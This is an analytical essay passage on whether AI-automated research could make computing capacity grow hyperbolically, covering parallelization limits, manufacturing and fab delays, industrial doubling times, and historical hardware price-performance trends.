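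Making researchers faster also avoids the duplication that comes from adding more of them. Two teams may repeat each other's work, but one team running twice as fast finishes in half the time with no extra repetition. If computing makes AI researchers faster instead of more numerous, the exponent is r = 2 − β. The table shows both cases, starting from growth of 35% a year, or a doubling every two years.

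| λ | β implied by the record | r with more researchers | Years to infinity | r with faster researchers | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.81 | 3.6 | 1.81 | 3.6 |
| ¾ | 0.15 | 1.60 | 4.8 | 1.85 | 3.4 |
| ½ | 0.10 | 1.40 | 7.2 | 1.90 | 3.2 |
| ¼ | 0.05 | 1.20 | 14.3 | 1.95 | 3.0 |

Heavy duplication delays the infinity by years if computing supplies more researchers, but brings it slightly closer if computing supplies faster ones. The figures for the case with more researchers are probably too optimistic, because they assume the λ that held while the industry grew over decades. Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worse when research expands suddenly, such as by doubling within a year. On the hyperbola, the research workforce would eventually have to double within weeks.

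### One fast researcher or a thousand slow ones

According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional test for an explosion is whether a technology has grown faster than the research that went into it. Chips pass easily, with density growing 35% a year and research effort about 7%. But the test treats all research input alike, and most recent growth in computing capacity has come from installing more chips. More chips can run more AI researchers at once but don't automatically make any one of them think faster.

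Computer engineers know this problem well from their own machines. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that some steps of a calculation must happen one after another, however many processors are available. The formula that bears his name, as Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, presents it, is

S = 1 / ((1 − α) + α/k)

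S is the overall speed-up, α is the share of the original time spent on work that can be split up, and k is the number of pieces that run side by side. If α is 90%, no number of processors can make the whole calculation more than ten times as fast. Coordinating the processors also takes time, and this work tends to be sequential too. In Végh's list of early supercomputers, a Convex machine with 4 processors reached 95% of its potential on a standard test, but an Intel machine with 512 reached only 3%, so it did the work of about 15 fully used processors.

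Végh stresses that the law covers any activity that people can only partly split up, including activities unrelated to computers. It also applies when k is the factor by which part of a job gets faster, so it can describe research in which AI speeds up some tasks and people still do the rest.

Suppose people still do a tenth of the work, measured by the time it took at the start. If the first doubling takes two years, their part takes 2.4 months per doubling however fast the computers become. The doubling time can never fall below that, so capacity never becomes infinite. If ideas also get 14% harder with each doubling, the people's part takes 14% longer each time. The doubling time then falls to about six months at the sixth doubling and lengthens from there, because by then another doubling of computing speeds up research by only 12%, less than the 14% rise in difficulty.

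A much smaller human share still makes a difference. If a fixed number of people do 1% of the work, the fastest ten consecutive doublings take about twelve and a half months, so growth just misses this reference's threshold for an effective explosion, a thousandfold rise within a year.

### Experiments that thinking cannot replace

AI systems could take over every research task that people do and still have to wait for results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers, and that limits on growth in computing power may slow progress. Chip research also depends on experiments, and many of these are harder because they involve physical materials.

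How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose that research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of thinking times the square root of the amount of experimentation. Doubling the thinking alone would then raise output by 41%, well above the 14% that chip research requires. But if each idea needs a fixed number of trials, doubling the thinking adds nothing once the laboratories are at capacity. Bloom and colleagues' data can't show which assumption is more accurate, because they measure effort by total spending, which doesn't separate researchers from equipment.

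*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for adding up such effects. The strength of each path by which a technology affects its own improvement is the product of the strengths of its links, and the total effect is the sum of the paths. Growth accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in the technology increases its rate of improvement by more than 1% in total. For chips, with a β of 0.2, the direct path contributes about 0.8%, so the path through automated research must contribute more than 0.2% for growth to accelerate by itself. This condition is equivalent to the 14% threshold.

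Their rule also shows why full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion, though I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow. Each link in the research loop can weaken as growth proceeds, because scarce experiments or equipment matter more once thinking is abundant. Growth can therefore accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

### Why Intel's computers did not speed up Intel

Chip engineers have long used existing chips to design new ones, so a weak version of the loop already exists. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky, who had earlier popularised the series of halving doubling times, explains why this hasn't produced an explosion. He imagines giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future. He guesses that the doubling time for chips would fall from 18 months to about 17, and that with computers ten years out of date it would rise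 to about 19. In his view, it would be badly wrong to expect the future computers to make research ten times as fast, with chips doubling every 1.8 months until they caught up.

His reason is that computing power does not limit the engineers. He supposes that Intel spends far more on salaries and factories than on computers for its researchers. At one doubling every 18 months, ten years of progress makes computers about 100 times better. If that speeds up research by only 6%, each doubling contributes less than 1%, far below the required 14%.

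Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited corrections. One commenter replied that modern chips have so many transistors that engineers can only design and check them with powerful simulations, which 1998 hardware couldn't run. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old computers together at a small cost for the company, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. Another commenter thought the bottleneck was getting circuits with smaller features to work reliably. Yudkowsky's 6% is only a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if it were far too low. If computers 100 times better made research 75% faster, each doubling would speed research up by only about 9%.

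The result changes completely if the engineers run on the chips instead of using them. Yudkowsky imagines them as uploads, human minds copied into software, and writes y for the amount of time they have experienced. Computer speed grows exponentially with y, and y passes faster on faster computers, so

dy/dt = e^y

This gives y = −ln(t* − t) and a computer speed of 1/(t* − t), which is a hyperbola. If these engineers received chips from six doublings ahead, growth would be 64 times as fast. If they ran at 256 times human speed, a problem that stalled progress for ten years of their time would delay the outside world by about two weeks.

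To make the example work, however, Yudkowsky has to move the chip buyers and factory investors onto the chips along with the engineers, and give the engineers robots and sensors that speed up at the same rate as the chips. He says that none of this is realistic. If the robots improved more slowly than the chips, growth would follow the robots' slower rate of improvement. Robin Hanson complained in the comments that the model omitted factors that even the simplest standard growth models include, and that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating.

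AI that can do research falls between Yudkowsky's two cases. It runs on chips, as his uploads do, so faster chips speed it up, but they don't speed up today's laboratories, factories and customers.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) disputes the growth assumptions in general. He writes about runaway growth in the intelligence of AI rather than in computing capacity, but most of his objections apply to both. He argues that runaway growth is an extraordinary claim that needs unusually strong evidence, that good ideas get harder to find, and that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. He adds that growth will meet physical limits, and that machine intelligence has risen much more slowly than the computing power behind it.

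As evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, Thorstad cites the 18-fold rise in chip research, and he argues that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement. But research speed also compounds. After 20 doublings, the next one would need about 15 times as much research as the first. If research speed had also doubled each time, it would be about a million times its starting level. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would therefore prevent an explosion only if something else kept research speed from rising nearly that much.

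Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom has the same weakness. Bostrom assumed that Moore's law came from a roughly constant research effort, and argued from this that each unit of improvement gets easier in proportion to a machine's capability. Thorstad is right that the effort was far from constant, but correcting the mistake for chips only lowers r from 2 to about 1.8.

Thorstad's point about the slow growth of intelligence is more serious. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

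If research follows the same pattern, each doubling of computing adds a fixed amount to research speed instead of doubling it. Even if ideas stayed equally hard, doubling times would then shrink only as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, too slowly for computing to become infinite in a finite time. If ideas got 14% harder with each doubling, the doubling times would never fall below about seven and a half months. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an even weaker case, an "intelligence fizzle", in which faster chips achieve so little more than the previous generation that Intel has no reason to build new factories.

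This objection has a good reply, at least for a loop that relies on speed. Thompson's evidence is about how much performance improves when more computing goes into a task. A computer that runs the same research program twice as fast finishes in half the time without being any more intelligent. The objection therefore applies mainly when the extra computing is used to make researchers smarter rather than faster, though faster researchers soon have to wait for experiments.

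The table shows how the doubling times change when different assumptions fail. In every case the first doubling takes two years.

| Change to the original series | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 months | 1.4 days | after 4 years |
| Each doubling needs 14% more research | 2.6 months | 4.8 days | after 4.7 years |
| People keep a tenth of the work | 3.8 months | 2.4 months | never |
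| People keep a tenth of the work, and each doubling needs 14% more research | 6.4 months | 8.2 months | never |
| Each doubling adds a fixed amount to research speed and needs 14% more research | 8.2 months | 8.0 months | never |

The hyperbola therefore depends on AI doing all the research, its speed rising nearly in step with computing, and nothing outside research causing delays. It doesn't require each doubling to take the same amount of research.

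Thorstad is also right that isolated successes are weak evidence for these assumptions. The philosopher David Chalmers compared the computer pioneer Alan Turing with an average person to defend the idea that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionally more intelligent machine. Thorstad replies that we can infer little about returns after many rounds of improvement from one example at the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained.

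### Adding physical growth to better technology

Everything so far concerns growth through research alone. Paul Christiano thinks hyperbolic growth is easier to get than this suggests, and he describes two ways it could happen.

One argument starts from physical expansion. As long as there is free energy to use, machines that build more machines can grow exponentially without any new technology. In the equation dx/dt = xʳ, copying alone gives r = 1. If the growing civilisation also improves its technology, r rises to 1 + α, where α depends on how quickly the returns to technology diminish. If α is above zero, x becomes infinite in a finite time, though that time may be far off.

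Christiano's other route requires sufficiently good returns to technology, meaning λ must be greater than β, but no physical expansion. He thinks information technology meets this condition, and that older technologies do too if doubling the food supply counts as doubling output.

He cites the past acceleration of growth as evidence, as he did in his reply to Felten. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, as a hyperbola requires. But the pattern didn't last. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that predicted an infinite population by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Extra output no longer led to proportionally more people, so more people no longer produced proportionally more ideas. AI could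 restore the link, because extra output can buy more computers to do research. Christiano acknowledges a debate about whether the historical record shows a true hyperbola or only a dramatic acceleration, but he expects growth to accelerate again if AI restores that link.

Others also think the physical side of the loop makes acceleration more likely. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a subjective probability of 65% that better chip technology could sustain accelerating progress by itself, and about 80% for the production of more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of output that pays for further research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

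Bottlenecks don't change their result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. In chip research, if each doubling needs 14% more research, the share of the original work that a fixed number of people still do must shrink by more than an eighth with every doubling.

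## Why delays in design and manufacture prevent a singularity

Even if AI did all the research on chips, factories would still have to make them. A better design becomes a working computer only after months of manufacturing, and sometimes after years of building new factories. The equation behind the hyperbola, dC/dt = kC², leaves out this delay. If the delay has any minimum length, capacity can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be very fast, and its speed depends largely on how short the delay can get.

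### Generation time and doubling time

The generation time is the time needed to complete one cycle of the research loop. Ord takes the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between one birth, infection or fission and the ones it leads to.

The doubling time also depends on how much each trip round the loop achieves. If the nth trip takes a time Tₙ and raises capacity from Aₙ₋₁ to Aₙ, the doubling time is

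Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

A loop that doubles capacity in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it in two seconds.

The doubling time can shrink toward zero while the generation time stays the same. Suppose that each generation takes a year to design and manufacture, and that successive generations multiply capacity by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling times are then 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months. The doubling time also halves repeatedly in Yudkowsky's series, but it does so after every doubling rather than once a year. After ten years, capacity has grown by a factor of about 10^308 but is still finite.

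### When improvement in steps can reach infinity

Ord proved in 2026 that when improvement comes in separate steps, capacity becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if:

1. the step times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, and
2. the gains add up without bound, so that capacity eventually passes every finite level.

Each step adds a finite amount of capacity. If the step times have no finite sum, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date, so capacity is still finite on that date. If the total gain has a limit, capacity stays bounded even after infinitely many steps. But if the step times have a finite sum and the total gain has no limit, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time, and capacity passes every level within that time.

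Large gains at each step can't produce a singularity if step times shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth step takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then about 10^620 in just over two years. But the total of the step times grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite.

In his opposite example, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. The steps take about 100.6 years in total, while the gains, though tiny, add up without limit. A therefore becomes infinite after about a century, although one day earlier it has risen by a total of only about 1,050.

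If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity at t = 1. If A² is instead the gain from a step that takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at t = 1, and then 6, 42 and 1,806 after the next three steps. This is faster than exponential growth, but it has no singularity.

Chip makers release improvements all the time, so progress may be better modeled as continuous than as a series of steps. Ord considers a continuous version in which today's growth depends on capacity a fixed time ago. This version has no singularity either, because growth over the next delay depends only on levels that capacity has already reached, which are finite.

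Yudkowsky's original series passes both of Ord's tests, but only because each full cycle, including the time to make the machines, is shorter than the last. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycle times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some cycles take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that manages its own work. But these improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and he expects them to stop producing gains quickly if nothing else changes.

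### A model with a minimum delay

Suppose the first doubling of computing capacity takes 24 months, of which 21 are research and 3 are manufacturing. Research speeds up in proportion to capacity, but manufacturing always takes 3 months. Counting from n = 0, the nth doubling takes

21 × 2^(−n) + 3 months

The first five doublings take 24, 13.5, 8.3, 5.6 and 4.3 months, and later ones settle at 3 months. The first N doublings together take

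42 × (1 − 2^(−N)) + 3N months

Research takes at most 42 months in total, no matter how many doublings there are. But manufacturing adds 3 months to each doubling, so the total time grows without limit. After four years, when the original series would reach infinity, capacity in this model has doubled three times and is partway through the fourth doubling.

The table shows the effect of other fixed delays. In each case the first doubling still takes 24 months in total.

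| Fixed delay per doubling | First 10 doublings | First 100 doublings | Yearly growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | infinite after 4 years |
| 1 day | 4.0 years | 4.3 years | about 10^110 times |
| 1 month | 4.7 years | 12.2 years | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 6.0 years | 28.5 years | 16 times |
| 1 year | 12.0 years | 102 years | 2 times |

With any delay, growth eventually becomes exponential, with a doubling time equal to the delay. An effective explosion would need a delay of about 37 days or less, so a three-month delay keeps growth well below one. With a one-day delay, growth is hard to distinguish from the hyperbola for almost four years.

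These results assume that every trip doubles capacity. If every trip added the same fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If each trip multiplied capacity by more than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential but finite. Ord finds a constant multiple quite plausible. He suggests that growth might begin as exponential, at a pace set by human research, and accelerate as AI shortens the generation time. It would then become exponential again, at a much faster pace set by machines, before levelling off as it approached some limit.

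### How long it takes to design and make chips

Engineers usually need two years or more to design a leading-edge chip. Most of this work is thinking, simulation and checking, so faster AI researchers could greatly shorten the design time.

Manufacturing is harder to speed up. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components industry, says manufacturing takes 12 weeks on average and more than six months for complicated products. Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. TechInsights' *Market Model* (2025) reports that average lead times, the wait between order and delivery, were 12.0 weeks for car chips and 13.2 weeks for other chips in the second quarter of 2025.

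Wafers spend part of this time queueing for machines. According to an article on EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers, a fab could easily cut the time to near its minimum, but only by making fewer chips. An automated industry could also shorten the queues by building spare machines. Neither method shortens the processing itself.

Computing capacity can double faster than every 12 weeks even if chips take 12 weeks to manufacture, because a fab starts new wafers long before it finishes the old ones. But the faster capacity grows, the more the industry must start wafers faster than it finishes them. If the chips themselves don't improve, doubling capacity every year means starting wafers about 17% faster than finishing them. Doubling every month means starting them nearly seven times as fast. Doubling every day would mean starting them 2^84, or about 2 × 10^25, times as fast, which would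 require a completely different way of making chips.

Starting more wafers eventually requires more fabs, which take years to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026) says that factories in general usually take one to two years to build. Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days. Binder thinks that robots working around the clock might finish a factory in three to six months, although specialised equipment can now take over a year to arrive.

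New lithography takes the longest. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers, and the most advanced ones, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light. Researchers made the first laboratory images with this light in the mid-1980s, but chipmakers began using it in mass production only around 2019. Ord likewise estimates that the loop that includes developing a successor to this technology takes decades.

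| Stage | Time today | What AI labour could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | two years or more | most of the design and checking | tests on manufactured chips |
| Making and testing it | 12 weeks to over 6 months | queues and transport | processing each layer |
| Building a fab | years | construction and planning | making and adjusting its machines |
| Developing new lithography | decades | theory, design and simulation | experiments and prototypes |

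### Three loops with different delays

Not all improvements require a new fab. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves.

In the software loop, AI writes better AI software, which runs on existing chips. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, about three months, though developers can make some post-training improvements much faster. This loop can raise effective compute, which is computing capacity multiplied by software efficiency, but it doesn't increase computing capacity itself.

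In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, ASML and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Fabs can often start making a new design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference to the world's total capacity. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year, so Davidson and his co-authors estimate that making as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months. A company could shorten the wait by giving more of the new chips to its researchers. Improvements that need new lithography machines take longer, because ASML has to build the machines and fabs have to install them.

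In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and make more chips, starting from the raw materials. The main delay is the years it takes to build a fab.

Davidson and colleagues don't think the slowest part of a loop has to limit the speed of the whole loop. AI would automate the fast parts first, and the resulting progress would help shorten the slow ones. They also argue that some slow parts, such as basic materials science, contribute only a small share of the progress. In one of their scenarios, software improves greatly over a few months, which leads to technology that makes fabs much quicker to build.

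This is a good argument against simply adding up today's delays, but it doesn't remove the minimum, because a delay shortened a hundredfold is still a delay. Better planning can eliminate the weeks a wafer spends waiting, but reducing the time spent on processing requires redesigning the physical process. Davidson and colleagues themselves think a takeoff within minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely, because computing is limited and new models take months to train.

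### Could industry double every month?

The chip production loop depends on how fast an automated economy could copy itself. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) estimate that with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, robots and other machines might double in number in about a year. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. Before robots replaced human workers, AI could also direct those workers better. Hadshar and Davidson guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold, but only once.

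They expect robots to become cheaper to make as industry gains experience. They think the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If improvement is smooth and the first doubling takes a year, this estimate gives the number of robots needed to reach each growth rate.

| Doublings of the robot stock needed to double its growth rate | Increase in robots before they double monthly | Increase before they double daily |
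|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 times | 365 times |
| 3 | 1,728 times | 49 million times |
| 5 | about 250,000 times | 6.5 trillion times |

Monthly doubling looks attainable in the most optimistic row. In the other rows, industry would first have to expand enormously, and growth might hit a limit before it reached that speed. Hadshar and Davidson mention this worry, because the Earth can support only so many robots.

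Hadshar and Davidson estimate the maximum speed at which a robot population could double by comparing robots with living things. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Hadshar and Davidson therefore consider a doubling time of days or weeks a reasonable limit for robots.

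The fruit fly figure also depends on the difference between doubling time and generation time. A fly takes about seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Davidson and colleagues calculate that two flies could become 202 in eight days if every egg survived. The population would then double about every 1.2 days, even though a generation takes about eight. A factory with an eight-day generation time could match that doubling time only by building a hundred copies of itself per generation.

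Commenters on *The Industrial Explosion* criticised the comparison from both sides. One saw no reason why evolution should have found the fastest possible design, so a superintelligent AI might do better than any animal. But fruit flies have the advantage of eating ready-made organic molecules, whereas a self-copying industry has to mine and refine its materials. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that more flexible computers might take longer to grow.

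Existing solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy used to make them, so another commenter objected that a solar-powered factory couldn't double faster than that. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) shows that this isn't a physical limit. Most of the material in a panel is there to make it last for decades, so Binder designs a thin plastic panel that lasts one year. The whole system, including batteries and a 1,000 km power line, generates the energy used to make it in about ten days.

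The system can't double that fast, because building the factories that make it also takes energy. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have produced little, so each panel has to generate enough energy to cover a larger share of what was used to build them. Including this and the construction delays raises the minimum doubling time to 16 days. With other designs and delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the minimum stays between about ten days and a month.

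Some of the remaining delays do not depend on labour. Refining copper takes about a week, because a stronger electric current would make the metal form uneven, branching deposits. A solar field finished at sunset can't produce power until morning.

Another objection is that robots need raw materials, whose prices would soar. Binder tested this using American data on what each industry buys from the others. He found that with full automation and no other new technology, the economy could double in about a year. Poorer ores would reduce its growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Oil is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the reserves, so industry would have to switch to other energy sources. The economy would also grow more slowly if it invested less than its whole output, doubling about every two years at moderate savings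 rates.

These estimates show what a well-organised automated economy could do. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a discussion forum objected that they give very little indication of how likely such growth is. Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling also assumes an economy already concentrated in mining, metals and machinery, which he estimates the United States would take several years to achieve.

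The biggest uncertainty for computing capacity is the chip industry. One commenter on Binder's first article expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck because it is complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's physical capital, so a larger industry could compensate for slow production, but he hadn't studied the sector in detail. In the later article, he accepts that chips, robots and vehicles could limit growth more than energy does, since they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. His finding that energy systems could double in weeks may therefore not apply to chip factories.

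## What measured hardware trends show

Growth in computing should settle into an exponential if delays in design and manufacture have a minimum length, but could follow a hyperbola if they don't. Measurements can help distinguish the two, because the doubling time stays constant on an exponential and shrinks to zero at t* on a hyperbola. Records of the computing speed that a dollar buys go back to 1890, and detailed estimates of AI chip sales begin in 2022.

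### How to tell the curves apart

On the general hyperbola, with exponent r, the next doubling takes

D = (1 − 2^(−(r−1))) × (t* − t)

The first bracket is a constant, so the doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*.

The best way to compare the curves is therefore to plot doubling time, rather than capacity, against the date. An exponential gives a horizontal line, a hyperbola gives a straight line that falls to zero at t*, and Kurzweil's double exponential gives a curve that flattens out without reaching zero. A line through any two falling doubling times will give a date when capacity becomes infinite, so a third is needed to check whether the trend is straight.

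### A century of price-performance

The longest record is of price-performance, which Gray calculated for each machine by multiplying operations per second by bits per operation, then dividing by the system's cost over three years. He found that it doubled every 7 years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year from 1985 until his lecture in 1999. Because the doubling time fell sevenfold, a single exponential does not fit the whole record.

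But a hyperbola doesn't fit these figures well either. If each doubling time applies to the middle of its period, a line through the first two reaches zero in about 1992, when price-performance was doubling once a year. A line through the second and third reaches zero in about 2009.

The most recent acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. Elsewhere in the lecture, Gray attributes the yearly doubling of server performance since 1985 to hardware that improved 60% a year and software that improved 40%. At 60% a year, hardware performance alone doubles every 18 months.

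Kurzweil's figures show less acceleration than Gray's because they start from a doubling time of three years instead of seven. In his figures, the doubling time fell from two years in the mid-twentieth century to one year by 2005. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in about 2060, half a century later than the date extrapolated from Gray's last two periods.

*The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) reports strong evidence of acceleration in similar records. It tested six datasets on information storage, bandwidth and the speed of computation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. The tests rejected simple exponential growth in all six, but not growth with shrinking doubling times. A hyperbola usually fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential.

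This is good evidence against one exponential for the whole period, but much weaker evidence for a hyperbola. If each new technology improved exponentially, but faster than the one before it, the combined record would still fail the test for a single exponential. Gray's record looks like this, with a constant doubling time within each period and all the acceleration at two changes of technology. The six datasets also share some of their causes, since electronics replaced mechanical parts in storage, communication and calculation. They come from a 2006 paper, so they can't show whether the acceleration continued after that.

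Nagy and colleagues think a good hyperbolic fit is a warning that the pattern of growth will have to change before t*. They don't expect anything to become infinite. They give human population as an example.

### The population hyperbola that ends in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a hyperbola that closely matched the growth of the world's population and became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They predicted that crowding would crush people to death, not that the population would actually become infinite.

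A simple hyperbola with that date is

N(t) = K / (2026.87 − t)

The world had about three billion people in mid-1960, which makes K about 200 billion. The table compares this curve with the actual population.

| Date | Hyperbola | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Mid-1970 | 3.5 billion | 3.7 billion |
| Mid-1980 | 4.3 billion | 4.4 billion |
| Mid-1990 | 5.5 billion | 5.3 billion |
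| Mid-2000 | 7.6 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Mid-2010 | 12.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| November 2022 | 50 billion | 8.0 billion |

The curve stayed within about 5% of the actual population from 1960 to 1990, but by 2022 it was six times the actual figure.

Population departed from this curve in its growth rate long before the totals showed it. On the curve, population should have been growing at 1.5% a year in 1960 and 2.6% by the late 1980s. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.8% by the late 1980s, mainly because women were having fewer children. The totals still matched then because a change in the growth rate takes decades to produce a large difference in population. Computing power can likewise appear on trend for years after its doubling time has stopped shrinking.

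On Princeton CITP's blog, Christiano also cited the history of population to dispute Felten's claim that virtually nothing grows super-exponentially. The growth rates he gave imply that population's doubling time fell from about 69,000 years to 70. He added that almost every measure of human output has accelerated over the long run, as the simplest economic models of self-sustaining growth predict.

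But Christiano acknowledged that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, and he expected progress to slow before it reached fundamental limits. He saw it as an open question whether growth could first rise to 10% or even 100% a year.

### Clock speeds and successive technologies

The clock speed of processors, the number of basic steps they take each second, followed a similar pattern. Personal computers went from about 5 million steps a second in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. Soon afterwards clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 billion, because faster chips produced more heat than engineers could remove at a reasonable cost. Had the old pace continued, processors would now take about 7 trillion steps a second.

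Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, so total performance kept growing even though each processor hardly sped up. This matters for the research loop because faster researchers produce hyperbolic growth more easily than additional researchers do. AI models can split much of their work between processors, so they can still get faster. But new chips no longer speed up every program automatically, as they did in the 1990s.

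Clock speed followed an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. One explanation for computing's long record of growth is that it combines a series of such curves, with the industry moving to a new technology as each old one ran out of improvements. Overall growth can then be exponential, or faster if each new technology improves more quickly than the last, but it can also slow down if the next technology is late. Kevin Kenny, commenting on Felten's essay, thought it nearly impossible to predict from the curve when growth will start to level off until that point is very close.

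### The 2023 dispute over the long curve

The 2023 essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* used successive S-curves to argue that most forecasts of price-performance were too low. Recent analyses had found doubling times of two to three years, but according to the essay, they covered only one technology, the graphics processor, and so missed the acceleration that comes from moving to the next.

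The author added a recent AMD graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and drew a super-exponential curve through it by eye. The curve's doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and kept shrinking after that. The author estimated that price-performance would rise roughly 1,000-fold by 2030 on this curve, compared with about tenfold on an ordinary exponential. A thousandfold rise in seven years would require a doubling every 8.4 months on average.

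In one reply, an AI researcher who used to design chips pointed out that, in a published list of the cheapest systems for their performance, the first hundredfold improvement took six years, from 1997 to 2003. The next took nine years, and the one after that took eleven, ending with the AMD card in the essay. A hundredfold improvement is about 6.6 doublings, so the average doubling time rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. By these figures, the trend had been slowing for two decades, even though the new point on Kurzweil's chart could still look close to the old curve.

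The author told critics who doubted the technology that prices could fall even if chips improved slowly. Another commenter cited reports that 80% to 90% of Nvidia's sale price was profit. Removing that margin would make chips five to ten times cheaper, but this could happen only once and would equal at most 3.3 doublings. The former chip designer said the reported margins left out research costs. He also said AMD, which made the card in the essay, had little room to cut prices because it earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023.

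Prices since then have followed the slower, exponential forecast. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Like Gray, it measured performance as operations per second multiplied by bits per operation. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or threefold along the fitted trend. The exponential forecast implied about a 2.5-fold rise over this period, and the super-exponential curve implied a nearly eightfold rise.

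This test is imperfect because the essay was about the cheapest hardware available, while Epoch AI's figures are averages that mostly reflect Nvidia's expensive chips. But even the best value on Epoch AI's list, Google's TPU v6e, offers only about 6.4 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip of early 2023. That figure overstates the TPU's value because it uses what Google pays to have the chip made instead of a market price.

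From 2023 to 2025, the fitted trend in performance per dollar is growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. This is slower than the yearly doubling Gray reported for 1985 to 1999, although his price covered a whole system and Epoch AI's covers only the chip. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, which is also one doubling every 1.7 years. If the acceleration Gray reported between the 1970s and the 1990s had continued as a double exponential, the doubling time would by now be a little over three months.

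### AI chips since 2022

The total capacity of AI chips has grown much faster than their price-performance. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with ranges where available.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capacity sold each quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months | 6–8 months |
| AI capacity sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6 times | 4.6 months | – |
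| AI capacity sold each quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5 times | 9 months | – |
| Total capacity of Nvidia chips | since 2019 | 2.3 times | 10 months | – |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months | – |
| Largest data centre | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3 times | 7 months | 5–10 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years | 1.4–2.3 years |

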